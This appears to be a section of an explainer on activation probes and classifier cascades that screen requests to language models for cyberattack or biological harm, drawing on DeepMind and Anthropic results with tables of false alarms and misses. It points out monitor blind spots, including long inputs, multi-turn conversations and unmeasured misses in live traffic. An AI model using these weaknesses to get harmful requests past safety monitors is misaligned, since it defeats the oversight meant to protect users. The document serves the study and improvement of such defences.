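A probe stays accurate on new data only if the features, and the way the probe combines them, still work there. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short inputs, and their test inputs included some up to about a million tokens long.

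The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens. If the 100 tokens of a harmful passage each score 5 and the other 99,900 tokens in the input score −1, the average is −0.99, and the probe misses the passage. Taking the highest score instead finds the passage, but a long harmless input has many more tokens that could score high by accident. Kramár and colleagues prefer a design that takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and then the maximum over windows.

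| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short input | False alarms, ordinary long input | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe (learned weighted average) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
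| Maximum over ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The five detectors were within about five points of one another on short attacks, so testing only on short inputs would have hidden the failures. In most of these failures, z still held the information but the readout no longer worked. An attention probe trained on long inputs missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, though this training took 22 times the resources. Every probe that kept false alarms low still had difficulty with conversations of several turns.

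The preferred probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model that checks the same input. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than with either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes that now run in Gemini.

### When the instruction defines the task

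The last detector in the table is an ordinary language model that received a written instruction to decide whether a text is a request for help with an attack. It has no head for this task. Its output layer scores possible next tokens and is the same for every task. If q is the instruction and x the text, the classifier is

h(x) = g(f(q, x)),

where g never changes and q selects the task.

If a model that takes an instruction q along with an input x is asked for the shape of a red triangle and then for its colour, the correct answers are "triangle" and "red". The output layer is fixed, so the same features z would produce the same answer to both questions. To answer both correctly, the model must therefore produce a different z for each. We can still call f(q, x) the features for a given instruction, but they no longer stay the same while a new head is trained for a new task. The Independence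 assumption fails, and a good result with one instruction doesn't show that the features under another instruction will work.

In one intermediate design, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a question about biological harm to each input and fitted a linear probe to the activations at the last token. In a language model that processes text from left to right, the added question doesn't change the activations of the text before it, so the system can reuse them and process only the question's tokens. They estimated that this adds about 3% to the computation, against 0.1% for a probe without the question, and the two performed about equally well.

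An instruction has the practical advantage of needing no labelled examples, but it offers less control than a probe. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other instructions without a significant improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when given an instruction, raised false alarms on 14.1% of harmless questions about computer security, compared with 6.7% for their preferred probe, whose threshold they could adjust on validation data.

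### What live traffic adds to laboratory tests

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their probe-based system in the background on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% on the traffic of another model, Claude Opus 4. The paper compares the system with three predecessors:

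| System | Computation relative to the previous generation | Share of live traffic flagged | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One large classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

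The saving in computation is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last figure is based on one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, and the system above it in the table would be expected to have between one and two in that many. Anthropic also describes the flag rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% it reported for its first system. Relative to the table's 0.073%, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems flagged less than the final one.

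Testing on live traffic can show whether a classifier's threshold carries over. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the single large classifier to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chat conversations, but it flagged 0.038% of real traffic. That rate can't be measured on a curated test set, because nobody knows in advance how often real users write things that resemble harmful requests. The mixture of real requests also affects the share of traffic that the probe passes on, which determines most of the cost.

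A flag is also weaker evidence of harm when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful. A system that flags 0.05% of requests flags 50 of those 100,000, so at least 49 of the 50 are harmless, however well the system scored on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples.

Misses are much harder to find in live data. Nobody labels the 99.95% of conversations that the system lets through, and checking a random sample would turn up almost no harmful ones. Estimates of how many harmful requests a probe misses therefore still come from test sets built for the purpose, and they are accurate only to the extent that real harmful requests resemble the ones in those sets.
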